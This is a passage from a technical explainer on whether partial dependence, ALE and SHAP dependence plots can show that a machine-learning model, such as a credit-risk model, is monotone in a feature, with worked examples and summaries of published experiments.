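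Kronseder's *PDP and Correlated Features*, a chapter of an online textbook from LMU Munich, gives a more concrete example. A made-up function predicts the size of a potato from the amounts of soil and water a farmer uses. It adds the two amounts unless one is far too large for the other, in which case the plant dies and the predicted size is zero. All 100 observations come from farmers who keep the two in proportion, so within the data more soil always means a bigger potato. The PD curve for soil is close to a straight line up to about half of the maximum amount and then bends, because it averages in combinations that are absent from the data, such as a lot of soil with hardly any water.

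### Why predictions are unreliable away from the data

Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors on the training rows. As Kronseder notes, it does not penalize what the model predicts elsewhere. Two models can therefore agree on every realistic input and differ widely on unrealistic ones.

With decision trees, the prediction for an input that never occurs depends on which feature the tree splits on. Suppose two features are always equal in the training data, both 0 or both 1, and the outcome equals their shared value. A tree that splits on the first feature and a tree that splits on the second both fit perfectly. For the input (1, 0), however, the first tree predicts 1 and the second predicts 0, and the data give no reason to prefer either. A forest with half its trees of each kind predicts 0.5.

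Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, found this pattern in a larger experiment. In each of 100 runs, they generated 200 rows with two strongly dependent features, only the first of which affected the outcome, and trained a random forest on them. Near the data, the forests' predictions followed the first feature. In the two corners without data, where one feature is high and the other low, predictions also changed with the second. Each tree's prediction there was a local average from one end of the data or the other, depending on its splits. The forests' PD curves therefore overstated the irrelevant feature's influence.

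Neural networks were less predictable. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on the same kind of data and found that the networks disagreed much more away from the data than near it. They suspect the cause is similar to what makes high-degree polynomials swing widely outside the range of the points they fit. So a developer who retrains a network could get a PD curve with a different slope even if predictions for real applicants barely change.

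Good accuracy on test data doesn't protect against this, because test rows normally come from the same region of the input space as the training rows. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, trained three models on 506 records of Boston house prices. A linear regression with interaction terms did best on the test set, explaining about 92% of the variation in prices, against 85% for a neural network and 80% for a random forest. But when they calculated SHAP values for one house, which also requires predictions for artificial rows, the regression predicted about −1,000 for one of those rows. The average house in the data is worth 22.5 on the same scale, and the regression's prediction for the real house was 6. A single prediction like that in a PD curve averaged over all 506 records would lower the curve by about 2 at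 that point.

Borgonovo and colleagues found that extrapolation had little effect on the random forest. That makes sense, since a forest's prediction is an average of training outcomes and can't fall outside their range. This limit prevents absurd values, but as the ten-value example shows, it doesn't prevent a slope in the wrong direction. People can also deliberately alter a model so that its plots mislead.

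### What the experiments measured

In *Generalized Functional ANOVA Diagnostics for High-Dimensional Functions of Dependent Variables* (2007), Hooker observed that common diagnostics can put too much emphasis on how a function behaves in regions of very low probability. Hooker and Mentch later remarked that researchers kept rediscovering the resulting errors, with no apparent effect on how often people used these diagnostics.

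Hooker and Mentch's main simulation tested permutation importance, which measures how much a model's accuracy drops when an analyst shuffles one feature's column. Shuffling creates the same kind of artificial rows as a PD curve. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features all had a weight of 1, and the first two were strongly dependent on each other, with a correlation parameter of 0.9. Hooker and Mentch trained random forests and neural networks on 2,000 rows in each of 50 runs. In both kinds of model, the two dependent features ranked above the other three with the same weight, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. When all the features were independent, the rankings were correct.

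With more data, up to 5,000 rows in one variant, the overrating disappeared when the dependence was weak, but some remained when it was strong. This simulation became the core of the 2021 paper *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation*, which has Zhou as a third author.

Borgonovo and colleagues reran the test, also with 2,000 rows and 50 repetitions. The two dependent features again scored too high in their forests, but in their neural networks the scores were about the same as in the independent case. The two teams trained their networks with different software, which may explain why their network results differed. Borgonovo and colleagues then restricted the shuffling so that the new rows kept the original dependence between the features. On the Boston data, this cut the regression's importance score for one feature, the share of land zoned for large plots, from about 220 to 0.72.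 A second way of restricting the shuffling cut it only to 54, so the amount of extrapolation left can depend heavily on how the analyst models the dependence.

These results show how much predictions for artificial rows can contribute to a summary, but none of them shows a PD curve with the wrong slope, because importance scores have no direction. The evidence on PD curves is more mixed. In Hooker and Mentch's simulation, the networks' PD curves varied more between runs when the features were dependent, and their ICE curves moved far from the true relationship.

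Kronseder drew PD curves for linear models, random forests and support vector machines, a type of model that can fit smooth curves, in 20 runs with 500 rows and three features each. When each feature added its own value to the outcome, a correlation of 0.9 between the first two did not distort the linear model's curves and barely distorted the forest's. The support vector machine's curves kept their shape but covered a narrower range. When the first feature instead acted through a wave, sin(3x₁), and the second still had a straight-line effect, the correlation more clearly distorted both features' curves for the forest and the support vector machine. If the second feature was an exact copy of the first, the two curves took on a similar shape, which roughly followed the combined effect.

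In another test, Kronseder deleted every row in which both features lay between 0 and 1.5. The curves moved away from the true effects, most when the features were also correlated.

These comparisons measure how well a curve recovers the rule that generated the data, not whether it describes the model correctly. If two features are copies of each other, a model can split their combined effect between them in any way without losing accuracy, and a PD curve may accurately show that split. Kronseder's distorted curves could therefore come from the models, the plots or both. The potato function avoids this ambiguity because it is known rather than learned, and the bend comes entirely from inputs outside the data.

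The linear models did well because, as Hooker and Mentch prove, the PD curve of a linear regression is a straight line whose slope is the feature's coefficient, however dependent the features are. The same reasoning covers any additive model. Changing a feature has the same effect for everyone, including people with combinations of features that never occur, so averaging over them does not distort the curve. Misleading curves of the kind in the seven-pair example require both dependence and interaction.

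### Leaving out the impossible rows

Averaging only over rows that are realistic at each value of the feature avoids impossible inputs, but Hooker and Mentch warn that it can attribute one feature's effect to another. Suppose the output in the seven-pair example were x₂. When x₁ is 0, the possible values of x₂ are 0 and 1, so the average output is 0.5. The average is 1 when x₁ is 1, and 1.5 when x₁ is 2. The new curve therefore rises steadily with x₁, even though the model ignores x₁.

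Hooker's 2007 method avoids this error. Functional ANOVA splits a function into a constant, a part for each feature, a part for each pair of features, and so on. To allow for dependence, Hooker weights the fit by how common each input is. For the first feature, the method looks for a function g of x₁ and a function h of all the other features that make

E[(f(X) − g(X₁) − h(X₂, X₃, …))²]

as small as possible, with the average taken over real combinations. Impossible inputs have zero weight. In the original seven-pair example, g(x₁) = −x₁ and h = 0 fit perfectly, so the method gives a falling line where the PD curve rises. If the output is x₂, it gives a flat line for x₁, as it should.

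The method needs an estimate of how common each combination is, which Hooker and Mentch expect to be inaccurate when there are many features. It also has to estimate h, which may depend on dozens of features. And g is still a single curve, so it can hide a minority whose predictions move in the opposite direction. ALE plots are simpler and use only small changes to real rows.

For ICE curves, Hooker and Mentch suggest marking the part of each curve that is realistic for its row. An analyst checking monotonicity on the data support could then ignore any decrease outside the marked part. They could mark the curves exactly in their simulation because they knew the feature distribution, but with real data the analyst has to estimate which part is realistic.

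### Which domain should count?

Someone who wants to know how a model treats real applicants has good reason to object to a curve that depends on impossible ones. But a guarantee for all inputs must also cover rare ones, because a deployed model may receive them. Molnar and colleagues accept that extrapolation can be the correct choice for studying a model's sensitivity outside the data. They describe methods such as PD as true to the model but not to the data.

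Rare combinations are also hard to tell from impossible ones. If one applicant in 100,000 has a certain combination, there is about a 90% chance that none of the 10,459 applications in the FICO data has it. A lender that scores a million applications a year would still see about ten. The model would have had no examples of that combination to learn from, and a monotonicity requirement may be one of the few safeguards those applicants have.

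The inquiry counts are different because their definitions rule out some combinations. An input with one of those combinations could reach the model only through an error, and the lender could program its software to reject it. The narrower domain would then be safe to rely on, since the model would never score anything outside it. Without such a check, a claim that an input "cannot occur" is a prediction about future applicants.

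Whether extrapolation is a defect depends on which inputs the requirement covers. If the model must be monotone on the extended support, an artificial row is a valid test case. One guarantee about SHAP values and unused features requires averaging over the extended support. If the requirement covers only the data support, a fall in the curve is a reason to find the rows that caused it and check whether both inputs in each counterexample could occur. For the FICO network, this would mean checking the 70% of applicants whose predicted risk rose, because the published figure doesn't separate possible altered applications from impossible ones.

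## Do accumulated local effects plots give a safer reading?

Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots are safer than PD plots in that they rely much less on inputs that never occur. As with PD, a falling ALE curve proves that a model is not monotone, and the counterexample it implies is usually more realistic. But a rising ALE curve doesn't prove that the model is monotone, because the curve is still an average.

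### Averaging changes instead of predictions

The simplest way to avoid impossible inputs is to average predictions only over rows whose feature value is close to a:

M(a) = E[f(a, Z) | feature = a].

Apley and Zhu (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, call a graph of this average a marginal plot, or M plot. As Hooker and Mentch warned, such an average mixes in the effects of other features, which can even reverse its slope. Suppose the model is x₁ − 3x₂, and rows with x₁ near a have an average x₂ of about a. Then M(a) = a − 3a = −2a. The M plot has a slope of −2, although raising x₁ by 1 with x₂ fixed always raises the output by 1. The model is monotone increasing in x₁, so a falling M plot doesn't even refute monotonicity. Statisticians call the same problem in regression omitted-variable bias.

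Apley and Zhu's solution is to average changes in the prediction instead of the predictions themselves. Each change compares a row with a copy of itself in which only x₁ differs, so the −3x₂ cancels out. For a smooth model, with f′(t, z) for the slope of the prediction as the feature passes t, the definition is

ALE(a) = ∫ E[f′(t, Z) | feature = t] dt − constant,

where the integral runs from the feature's lowest value up to a. At each value t, the formula averages the slope over people who actually have that value, and the integral then adds up these average slopes. Trees have jumps instead of slopes, so for them Apley and Zhu use differences across narrower and narrower intervals.

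### How to compute an ALE curve

An analyst first divides the feature's range into K bins. Apley and Zhu place the edges at quantiles, so each bin holds about n/K of the n rows. The analyst then runs the model twice for every row, once with the feature at the lower edge of the row's bin and once with it at the upper edge, and leaves the other features as they are. If e₀, e₁, …, e_K are the edges and bin k holds n_k rows, the average change in that bin is

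D_k = (1/n_k) × Σ [f(e_k, zᵢ) − f(e_{k−1}, zᵢ)],

where the sum covers only the rows in bin k. The height of the curve at e_k is D₁ + D₂ + … + D_k, minus a constant that makes the average height over all rows zero.

Here is the calculation for the model x₁ − 3x₂ with four rows and two bins, from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2.

| x₁ | x₂ | Prediction | At lower edge | At upper edge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
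| 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | −1.3 | −2.1 | −1.1 | 1 |
| 1.3 | 1.2 | −2.3 | −2.6 | −1.6 | 1 |
| 1.7 | 1.8 | −3.7 | −4.4 | −3.4 | 1 |

The average prediction is −1 in the first bin and −3 in the second, so an M plot falls by 2. The average change is 1 in both bins, so the ALE curve has heights 0, 1 and 2 before centring. Apley and Zhu's formula assigns each row the height at its bin's upper edge, so centring subtracts 1.5 and gives final heights of −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5, where only the differences between heights are meaningful.

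An accumulated local effects plot needs two predictions per row, regardless of the number of bins. For the 10,459 applications in the FICO data, that is 20,918 predictions, compared with 522,950 for a partial dependence curve with 50 grid values.

### How ALE and PD compared in tests

Apley and Zhu first compared the plots on 200 artificial rows that lay close to the line x₂ = x₁, with the outcome x₁ + x₂². They fitted a regression tree with 100 leaves. At low values of x₁, the PD curve was much too high because it averaged in predictions for low x₁ combined with high x₂, where there were no rows and the tree overestimated the outcome. The ALE curves came close to the correct straight line for x₁ and the correct parabola for x₂. The M plots for the two features looked much alike because each mixed the effects of both features.

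They then added noise to the outcome and trained a small neural network on each of 50 fresh datasets. The ALE curves were close to the true effects every time. Many of the PD curves were too inaccurate to be of much use.

These tests, like Kronseder's, compared the plots with the rule that generated the data, not with the fitted model. They are therefore good evidence that ALE is better for learning about the world when features are strongly dependent, but they don't show that ALE describes the fitted model more faithfully.

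Their example with real data bears more directly on monotonicity. They trained a neural network to predict hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from 17,393 hours of records. One of the 11 features was the "feeling temperature", which is highly correlated with the actual temperature. The ALE curve for feeling temperature rises to about 26 degrees Celsius and then falls, while the PD curve for the same network rises all the way, even above 40 degrees.

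Apley and Zhu prefer the ALE curve because it agrees with common sense. Whether or not the curve matches how cyclists behave, its falling part proves that the network sometimes predicts fewer rentals when only the feeling temperature goes up. Someone who checked the network for monotonicity with the PD plot would have wrongly passed it.

### What a rising or falling ALE curve proves

The proof for PD curves also works for ALE curves. If the model is monotone, none of the prediction changes that ALE averages is negative, so the curve never falls. If the curve does fall across a bin, at least one row in that bin gives a counterexample when the feature is set to the bin's lower and upper edges. With narrow bins, both inputs are close to a real row, so they are more likely to be possible than the inputs in a PD counterexample, which may combine one person's income with a very different person's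 debts.

The converse fails for ALE just as it does for PD. When the feature is independent of the others, the rows near any value are a representative sample of all rows, and so

E[f′(t, Z) | feature = t] = E[f′(t, Z)],

which is the slope of the PD curve. The two curves then have the same shape and hide the same falls. Take the credit model in which each income step adds a point for 80% of applicants and costs the other 20% two points. If the two groups are equally common at every income, its ALE curve rises by 0.4 per step, exactly like its PD curve.

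When features are dependent, the PD and ALE curves weight people differently. Suppose the 20% group makes up half of the applicants with high incomes. The ALE curve's slope there is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, so it reveals the problem, while the PD curve still doesn't. Conversely, if a group's scores would fall only at incomes that nobody in the group has, the PD curve may dip, but the ALE calculation doesn't include that group at those incomes.

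An ALE curve generally uses far fewer comparisons than a PD curve. With the FICO data, a PD curve with 50 grid values uses 512,491 changes in prediction between neighbouring values, 49 for each row, while an ALE curve uses 10,459, one for each row. ALE bins can miss a dip between their edges, just as a PD grid can miss one between its values.

As with ICE curves, a program can list every negative change before averaging hides it, without any extra predictions. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, use the individual changes to measure a feature's importance. They add up the changes along many paths through the data, which gives a collection of curves instead of one, and use the variance of the collection as the measure. Opposite effects in different parts of the data then no longer cancel. The variance doesn't show whether changes are positive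 or negative, so it can't replace the list of negative changes. But if it is larger than the variance of the ordinary ALE curve, the feature interacts with others, and the ordinary curve may not show some falls in the prediction.

### A U-shaped curve made from straight lines

When features are dependent and interact, an ALE curve can have a shape that no individual prediction follows. Apley and Zhu discuss the model x₁x₂, where both features are standard normal with correlation ρ.

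For a given row, x₂ is fixed, so the ICE curve is a straight line through zero with slope x₂. It rises if x₂ is positive and falls if x₂ is negative. Averaged over all rows, x₂ is zero, so the PD curve is flat. Among rows with x₁ = t, however, the average of x₂ is ρt. The ALE curve therefore has slope ρt at t, and integrating and centring gives

ALE(x₁) = ½ρ(x₁² − 1).

With ρ = 0.9, the curve falls from 1.35 at x₁ = −2 to −0.45 at x₁ = 0, then rises back to 1.35 at x₁ = 2. No row's prediction falls and then rises as x₁ increases, though a reader might conclude that from the curve. The curve slopes down on the left because x₂ tends to be negative in rows with low x₁, and up on the right because x₂ tends to be positive in rows with high x₁.

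Apley and Zhu warn against reading an ALE curve as the effect of moving one feature across its whole range while the others stay fixed. They say this reading is wrong even for an additive model if the features are strongly dependent, because most of that path would lie outside the data. But monotonicity on the extended support is a requirement on the model's predictions along that path, while an ALE curve adds up average changes in prediction over short intervals, with different people in each interval.

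ALE is the more useful of the two curves for a monotonicity check here. It falls in one half and rises in the other, which proves that the model is neither monotonically increasing nor monotonically decreasing in x₁. The flat PD curve is consistent with a requirement that the model be increasing and with a requirement that it be decreasing.

### Grömping's case for partial dependence

The statistician Ulrike Grömping regards this behaviour as a defect. Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, studied the model

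f = 200 + x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.1x₁x₂,

where x₁ averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and x₂ averages 50 with a standard deviation of 5. Raising x₂ by 1 changes the output by −0.5 + 0.1x₁, which is 0.5 on average. The PD curve for x₂ is a straight line with this slope, whatever the correlation between the features. The ALE curve depends on the correlation:

| Correlation | PD curve for x₂ | ALE curve for x₂ |
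|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.5x₂ + constant | 2.3x₂ − 0.018x₂² + constant |
| 0 | 0.5x₂ + constant | 0.5x₂ + constant |
| 0.9 | 0.5x₂ + constant | −1.3x₂ + 0.018x₂² + constant |

The model is the same in every row of the table and contains no x₂² term. The curvature comes from the interaction, because people with different values of x₂ also have different values of x₁. Grömping points out that an M plot has a similar quadratic term that is twice as large. In Grömping's view, ALE plots therefore have the same problem when averaging changes in predictions that M plots have when averaging the predictions themselves, and "must be considered as defective". For the product models that Friedman described, the PD curve has the right shape even when the features are dependent, while the ALE curve is guaranteed to have it only when they are independent.

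Apley and Zhu had already replied to this line of argument, calling the debate "largely academic". They say that when features are dependent and interact strongly, it is unclear whether a single curve per feature means anything, so nobody should read one without also looking at the interaction. Grömping answers that the same argument would also excuse the M plot. That goes too far, because an M plot is wrong even for additive models like x₁ − 3x₂, which ALE handles correctly. But Grömping is right that a reader can easily mistake the bend in an ALE curve for a bend in the model.

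The dispute is about what "the effect of x₂" should mean, which a monotonicity check doesn't need to settle. In Grömping's model, the output falls with x₂ for anyone with x₁ below 5, about 0.6% of people. The PD curve doesn't reveal them, because it rises at every correlation. With a correlation of −0.9, those people are concentrated at high values of x₂, and the exact ALE curve turns down above x₂ = 63.9. The feature of ALE that Grömping objects to therefore exposes the violation, although so few rows lie beyond 63.9 that a plot drawn from a sample could easily miss the downturn.

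Grömping accepts that PD extrapolates badly for flexible models. On 2,000 artificial rows with a correlation of −0.9, a random forest explained 95.3% of the variation in the training data, almost as much as a correctly specified linear model (96.2%). But over a grid of inputs that included the empty corners, the forest's mean squared error was 336, compared with 0.044 for the linear model. Each split in the forest could use only one randomly chosen feature. The forest's ICE curves for x₂ mostly rose slightly near the real rows and fell elsewhere, and its PD curve was almost flat. The ALE curve gave a better picture of the data because it picked up the rising pieces, climbing fairly strongly through the middle of the range. Outside the middle it fell slightly, which proves that the forest is not monotone in x₂, but the curve gives little idea of how widely the predictions fall away from the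 real rows.

Grömping recommends PD plots with ICE curves and a marked point for each row's actual prediction. For strongly dependent features, Grömping adds a stratified version. The analyst groups rows by a related feature and draws a separate PD curve for each group, using only values of the plotted feature that occur in that group. For the forest above, grouping by x₁ gave rising curves for three quarters of the rows and a slightly falling curve for the quarter with the lowest x₁. A group's curve can still hide a minority of rows with a different pattern, but if the curve falls, the fall comes from fairly realistic inputs.

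### Impossible inputs in wide bins

ALE reduces extrapolation but doesn't eliminate it, because it still moves each row to the edges of its bin. In an earlier example, a model returned −x₁ for seven possible pairs of values but −7 and 5 for the two impossible pairs, and its PD curve rose at every step. Suppose the ALE calculation puts the five rows with x₁ equal to 0 or 1 in the first bin and the two rows with x₁ = 2 in the second. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 changes the output by −1 for four of the rows in the first bin. The fifth row is (1, 2), and its lower edge is the impossible pair (0, 2), so its change is −1 − (−7) = 6. The average change in the first bin is therefore (6 − 4)/5 = 0.4. In the second bin, both changes are −1. The ALE curve thus rises by 0.4 and then falls by 1, although the model's output always falls as x₁ rises between possible pairs.

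Narrower bins can't help here, because x₁ takes only whole values. FICO's inquiry counts have the same problem. An applicant whose only inquiry is more than a week old has a value of 1 for both counts, and lowering only the first to 0 produces an impossible record.

Long tails also produce wide bins. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), which introduces a rule-based prediction method, uses 20 quantile bins for each continuous feature, so each holds about 5% of the rows. If nearly all incomes are below 100 thousand dollars but one is 2 million, the top bin stretches from below 100 thousand to 2 million. The calculation then includes the model's predictions for everyone in that bin at an income of 2 million. Apley and Zhu used 100 bins in the bicycle example. Using more bins makes each one narrower but leaves fewer rows in it.

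### Estimation error

An ALE curve can change a lot from sample to sample when each bin has few rows. In *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) divide the error of PD and ALE curves into four components. They measure this error against the curve of the true relation between the features and the outcome.

- Model bias is the systematic difference between the models that a training method produces and the true relation.
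- Model variance is the variation between models trained on different samples.
- Estimation bias is the systematic difference between the calculated curve and the exact curve of the fitted model. For ALE, it can come from empty bins and from using a limited number of bins.
- Estimation variance is the variation that comes from drawing the curve of one fixed model with different rows.

For a PD curve estimated from n rows, the estimation variance is proportional to 1/n. For an ALE curve with K equally full bins, each bin average has a variance proportional to K/n, and these errors add up along the curve. Narrower bins tend to contain smaller changes in the prediction, so for a smooth model extra bins do less harm than the factor K suggests. If the feature has no interactions in the model, the prediction changes by the same amount for every row in a bin, and this part of the variance is zero.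 The same is true of a PD curve after centring.

To measure the components, Heiß and colleagues generated samples of 1,250 and 10,000 rows from three known functions. They used two kinds of model, XGBoost boosted trees and an additive spline model with added terms for pairs of features. They tuned one version of each model properly and deliberately overfitted another, so that it learned noise in its training data. They calculated each curve on all the training rows, on a fifth of the rows held back for validation, and by five-fold cross-validation, which averaged the curves of five models, each trained on four fifths of the rows and its curve drawn on the remaining fifth. They repeated everything 30 times, and drew 30 new datasets for each fixed model to isolate estimation variance.

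One of the functions, a standard test case known as Friedman1, is

10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − ½)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅,

with all features independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. For x₁ and samples of 1,250 rows, the total variance of the XGBoost curves was as follows.

| Curve and model | Training data | Validation data | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE, overfitted | 1.02 | 4.66 | 0.66 |
| ALE, tuned | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
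| PD, overfitted | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

A variance of 4.66 means that the curve typically deviated from its average by about 2.2 units, while the true effect of x₁ covers a range of only about 7. The validation set had 250 rows for roughly 100 bins, or two or three rows per bin. Heiß and colleagues found that using training data added little bias, even for overfitted models, and concluded that its larger number of rows usually matters more. They suggest cross-validation when a model may be overfitted. Their study covers only two kinds of model and few features.

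That advice is for people who want to learn the true relation. An analyst certifying a property needs to know about one fitted model, so model bias and model variance don't matter. Cross-validation is the wrong choice here, because it averages the curves of five other models, none of which the lender will use. The average could hide a fall in one of the five, or show a fall that the final model doesn't have. Training, validation and artificial rows are all fine for finding counterexamples.

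Estimation error can't make a monotone model's ALE curve fall, however small the sample, because the model has no negative changes to average. Noise appears only if the prediction changes by different amounts for rows in the same bin, which means that the feature interacts with others. In the overfitted XGBoost models, the ALE curves for x₄ had an estimation variance of 3.84 on validation data, although x₄ has no interactions in the true function. Heiß and colleagues point out that XGBoost may learn interactions that aren't there. A jagged ALE curve can therefore reflect the fitted model's actual behavior.

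Small bins can make violations easier to see. In the credit model with the 80% and 20% groups, suppose each bin covers one income step. If a bin contains two random applicants, its average falls whenever at least one of them belongs to the 20% group, and the chance of this is 36%. With 100 such bins, some falls are practically certain. If each bin contains 100 applicants, the average falls only when more than a third of them belong to the group, which has a chance of less than 1 in 1,000. More data therefore improves the curve's estimate of the average but makes the curve less likely to reveal individual falls.

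### Changes in the population or the model

A lender may draw a plot for one population and use the model in another, and the curve can reverse direction between the two even though the model hasn't changed. *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that returns 1 if x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and 0 otherwise. If x₂ is positive for 60% of people, the PD curve for x₁ rises from 0.4 to 0.6 at zero. If x₂ is positive for 40%, the curve falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

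Baniecki and colleagues prove limits on how far such changes can move a curve. They measure the change in the population by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the model's predictions always lie between −B and B, a PD curve can move by at most

2B × (distance between the old and new distributions of the other features).

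In the example, B is 1 and the distance is 0.2, so the limit is 0.4, but the curve moves by only 0.2. A rise between two points is guaranteed to remain only if it is more than twice the limit, since the higher point could move down and the lower one up.

For ALE, the limit is

2L × (a − lowest value of the feature) × (largest distance at any value of the feature),

where L is the steepest slope that the model can have, and the distance now compares the other features among people with the same value of the feature. This limit grows from left to right, because errors accumulate along the curve. It doesn't apply to trees, whose jumps have no maximum slope.

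In experiments with neural networks, Baniecki and colleagues altered the rows used to draw the curves and left the networks unchanged. On a small diabetes dataset, an algorithm that searched for the most damaging alterations could change most of the curves drastically. PD curves were more stable on average than M plots. Baniecki and colleagues didn't include ALE in this test.

The researchers did include accumulated local effects (ALE) plots in a test that changed the networks. On six datasets, including FICO's home-equity data, they added random noise to the weights of trained networks, one layer after another. An informative plot should change a lot when the model does, but in many cases the ALE curves changed much less than the partial dependence curves and marginal plots. So a developer who retrains or modifies a network can't assume that it has kept a property because its ALE plot looks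 the same.

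## What can a SHAP dependence plot show about monotonicity?

PD and ALE curves average over many people, so they can hide a minority whose predictions fall. A SHAP dependence plot has one point per row, but each point is itself an average over many altered versions of that row, and neighbouring points usually belong to different people. The points can therefore fall when the model is monotone, and they can all rise when it isn't.

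### How to compute a SHAP value

SHAP divides a prediction among the features with a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the payoff of a cooperative game among its players. The features are the players, and the prediction is the payoff. Let v(S) be the model's average output when we know only the features in the set S. Now suppose that we learn a row's features one at a time, in random order. A feature's SHAP value is the average change in v at the moment we learn that feature. With d features, the formula is

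φⱼ = Σ [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S and j) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of features other than j, and |S| is the number of features in S. The factor with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. A row's SHAP values add up to its prediction minus the average prediction.

The formula doesn't specify how to fill in the features we don't know yet. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, set out the two main choices:

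- Interventional SHAP uses v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], which draws the unknown features from their distribution in the whole population.
- Observational SHAP uses v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], which draws them from their distribution among people who share the known values.

For an applicant with a high income, interventional SHAP averages over all applicants' debts, while observational SHAP averages only over the debts of high earners. The two methods give the same values when the features are independent.

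With two features, the interventional formula reduces to

φ₁ = ½ [PD₁(x₁) − average prediction] + ½ [f(x₁, x₂) − PD₂(x₂)],

where PD₁ and PD₂ are the partial dependence curves of the two features. Half of the SHAP value thus comes from the PD curve, which is the same for everybody, and the other half depends on the row's own prediction.

To draw the dependence plot, an analyst calculates SHAP values for a sample of rows, often about a thousand, and plots each row's SHAP value for one feature against the feature's value in that row. Mayer (2022), in *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model*, notes that rows with the same feature value can have different SHAP values, and takes this vertical scatter as a sign of interaction.

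### A guarantee for one row at a time

In a monotone model, raising one feature of a row while leaving the others alone never lowers that feature's interventional SHAP value. The SHAP value of feature j is a weighted sum of differences v(S and j) − v(S), where each S is a set of other features. When j rises from a to b, v(S) stays the same because the calculation fills j in from the data. But v(S and j) now averages predictions with j at b instead of a. Each new prediction differs from an old one only in feature j, so in a monotone model it can't be lower. The weights are all positive, so the sum can't go down either.

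The proof holds even if the features are dependent or interact. Like the proof for PD curves, it requires the model to be monotone on the extended support.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call this property demand monotonicity. Chen (2023), in *Can I Trust the Explanations?*, traces it to a 1999 article on sharing joint costs by Eric Friedman (not the Friedman who introduced partial dependence) and Hervé Moulin. In the article's setting, several users share the cost of a service, and the total cost never falls when someone asks for more. Demand monotonicity requires that nobody can reduce their own bill by asking for more.

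Sundararajan and Najmi use the cost-sharing results to analyse baseline Shapley values, which fill in unknown features from one fixed reference input, the baseline. They show that baseline Shapley is the only attribution method that satisfies demand monotonicity together with several other conditions. Interventional SHAP averages these values over baselines drawn from the data, which preserves demand monotonicity.

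Integrated gradients, another popular attribution method, lacks the property. It follows a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up each feature's effect on the prediction along the way. Chen compares the methods on the function x₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂), which increases with x₁ when both features are positive. With a baseline of (0, 0), the baseline Shapley value of x₁ is x₁x₂ / [2(x₁ + x₂)], while integrated gradients gives x₁x₂² / (x₁ + x₂)². Raising x₁ from 1 to 3 has the following effects.

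| x₁ | x₂ | Prediction | Baseline Shapley value of x₁ | Integrated gradients for x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.1875 |

The prediction rises, but the integrated-gradients share of x₁ falls. Raising x₁ changes the whole path from the baseline. The function's slope with respect to x₁ is 1/16 along the new path, down from 1/4 along the old one, which more than cancels the threefold increase in x₁'s distance from the baseline.

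If changing only one feature lowers its interventional SHAP value, the model is therefore not monotonic in that feature. A drop in the feature's integrated-gradients share doesn't show this. The SHAP comparison has limited practical use, however, because an analyst who can make it can also run the model on the two inputs and check whether the prediction fell.

### Why the points can fall in a monotone model

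In most datasets, few pairs of rows differ in only one feature, so a dependence plot mainly compares people who also differ in other ways. Suppose the model is x₁x₂, and the features are independent, never negative and have an average of 1. The model is monotone in x₁, because x₂ is never negative. The two PD curves are x₁ and x₂, and the average prediction is 1, so

φ₁ = ½ (x₁ − 1 + x₁x₂ − x₂) = ½ (x₁ − 1)(x₂ + 1).

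The SHAP value for x₁ is ½ × 0.5 × 4 = 1.0 in the row (1.5, 3) and ½ × 1 × 1 = 0.5 in the row (2, 0). The plot falls between these points, even though x₁ rises from 1.5 to 2, because x₂ drops from 3 to 0. If only x₁ had changed, the SHAP value at (2, 3) would have been 2.0.

Drawing a trend line through the points removes this effect when the features are independent. In the product model, the average of φ₁ over x₂ is then x₁ − 1, which is the PD curve minus the average prediction. The exact trend line has this relation to the PD curve in any model with independent features, so a fall in it would refute monotonicity. But a trend line estimated from a sample can fall by chance, because it compares different rows at each feature value, whereas a PD curve uses the same rows throughout. If the features are dependent, even the exact trend line can fall when the model is monotonic. In the product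 model, it can fall above x₁ = 1 if rows with higher x₁ tend to have much lower x₂.

Some credit researchers treat falling points in a SHAP dependence plot as evidence of a defect. *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction* (2025) plots SHAP values for borrowers' FICO scores to show how monotonicity constraints correct "unreasonable model behavior". The unconstrained model may well have been non-monotone, but falling points can't prove it unless the analyst also compares predictions for the same borrower at different scores.

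### Observational and path-dependent SHAP

With observational SHAP, increasing only the plotted feature in one row can lower that feature's SHAP value, even when the model is monotone. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example with the model 100x + y and three equally likely rows.

| x | y | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 101 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

The average prediction is about 67.3. Only one row has y = 0, and its prediction is 100. The two rows with y = 1 have an average prediction of 51, and the two with x = 1 have an average of 100.5. The observational SHAP values of y for the two rows with x = 1 are therefore

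y = 0: ½ (100 − 67.3) + ½ (100 − 100.5) ≈ 16.1

y = 1: ½ (51 − 67.3) + ½ (101 − 100.5) ≈ −7.9.

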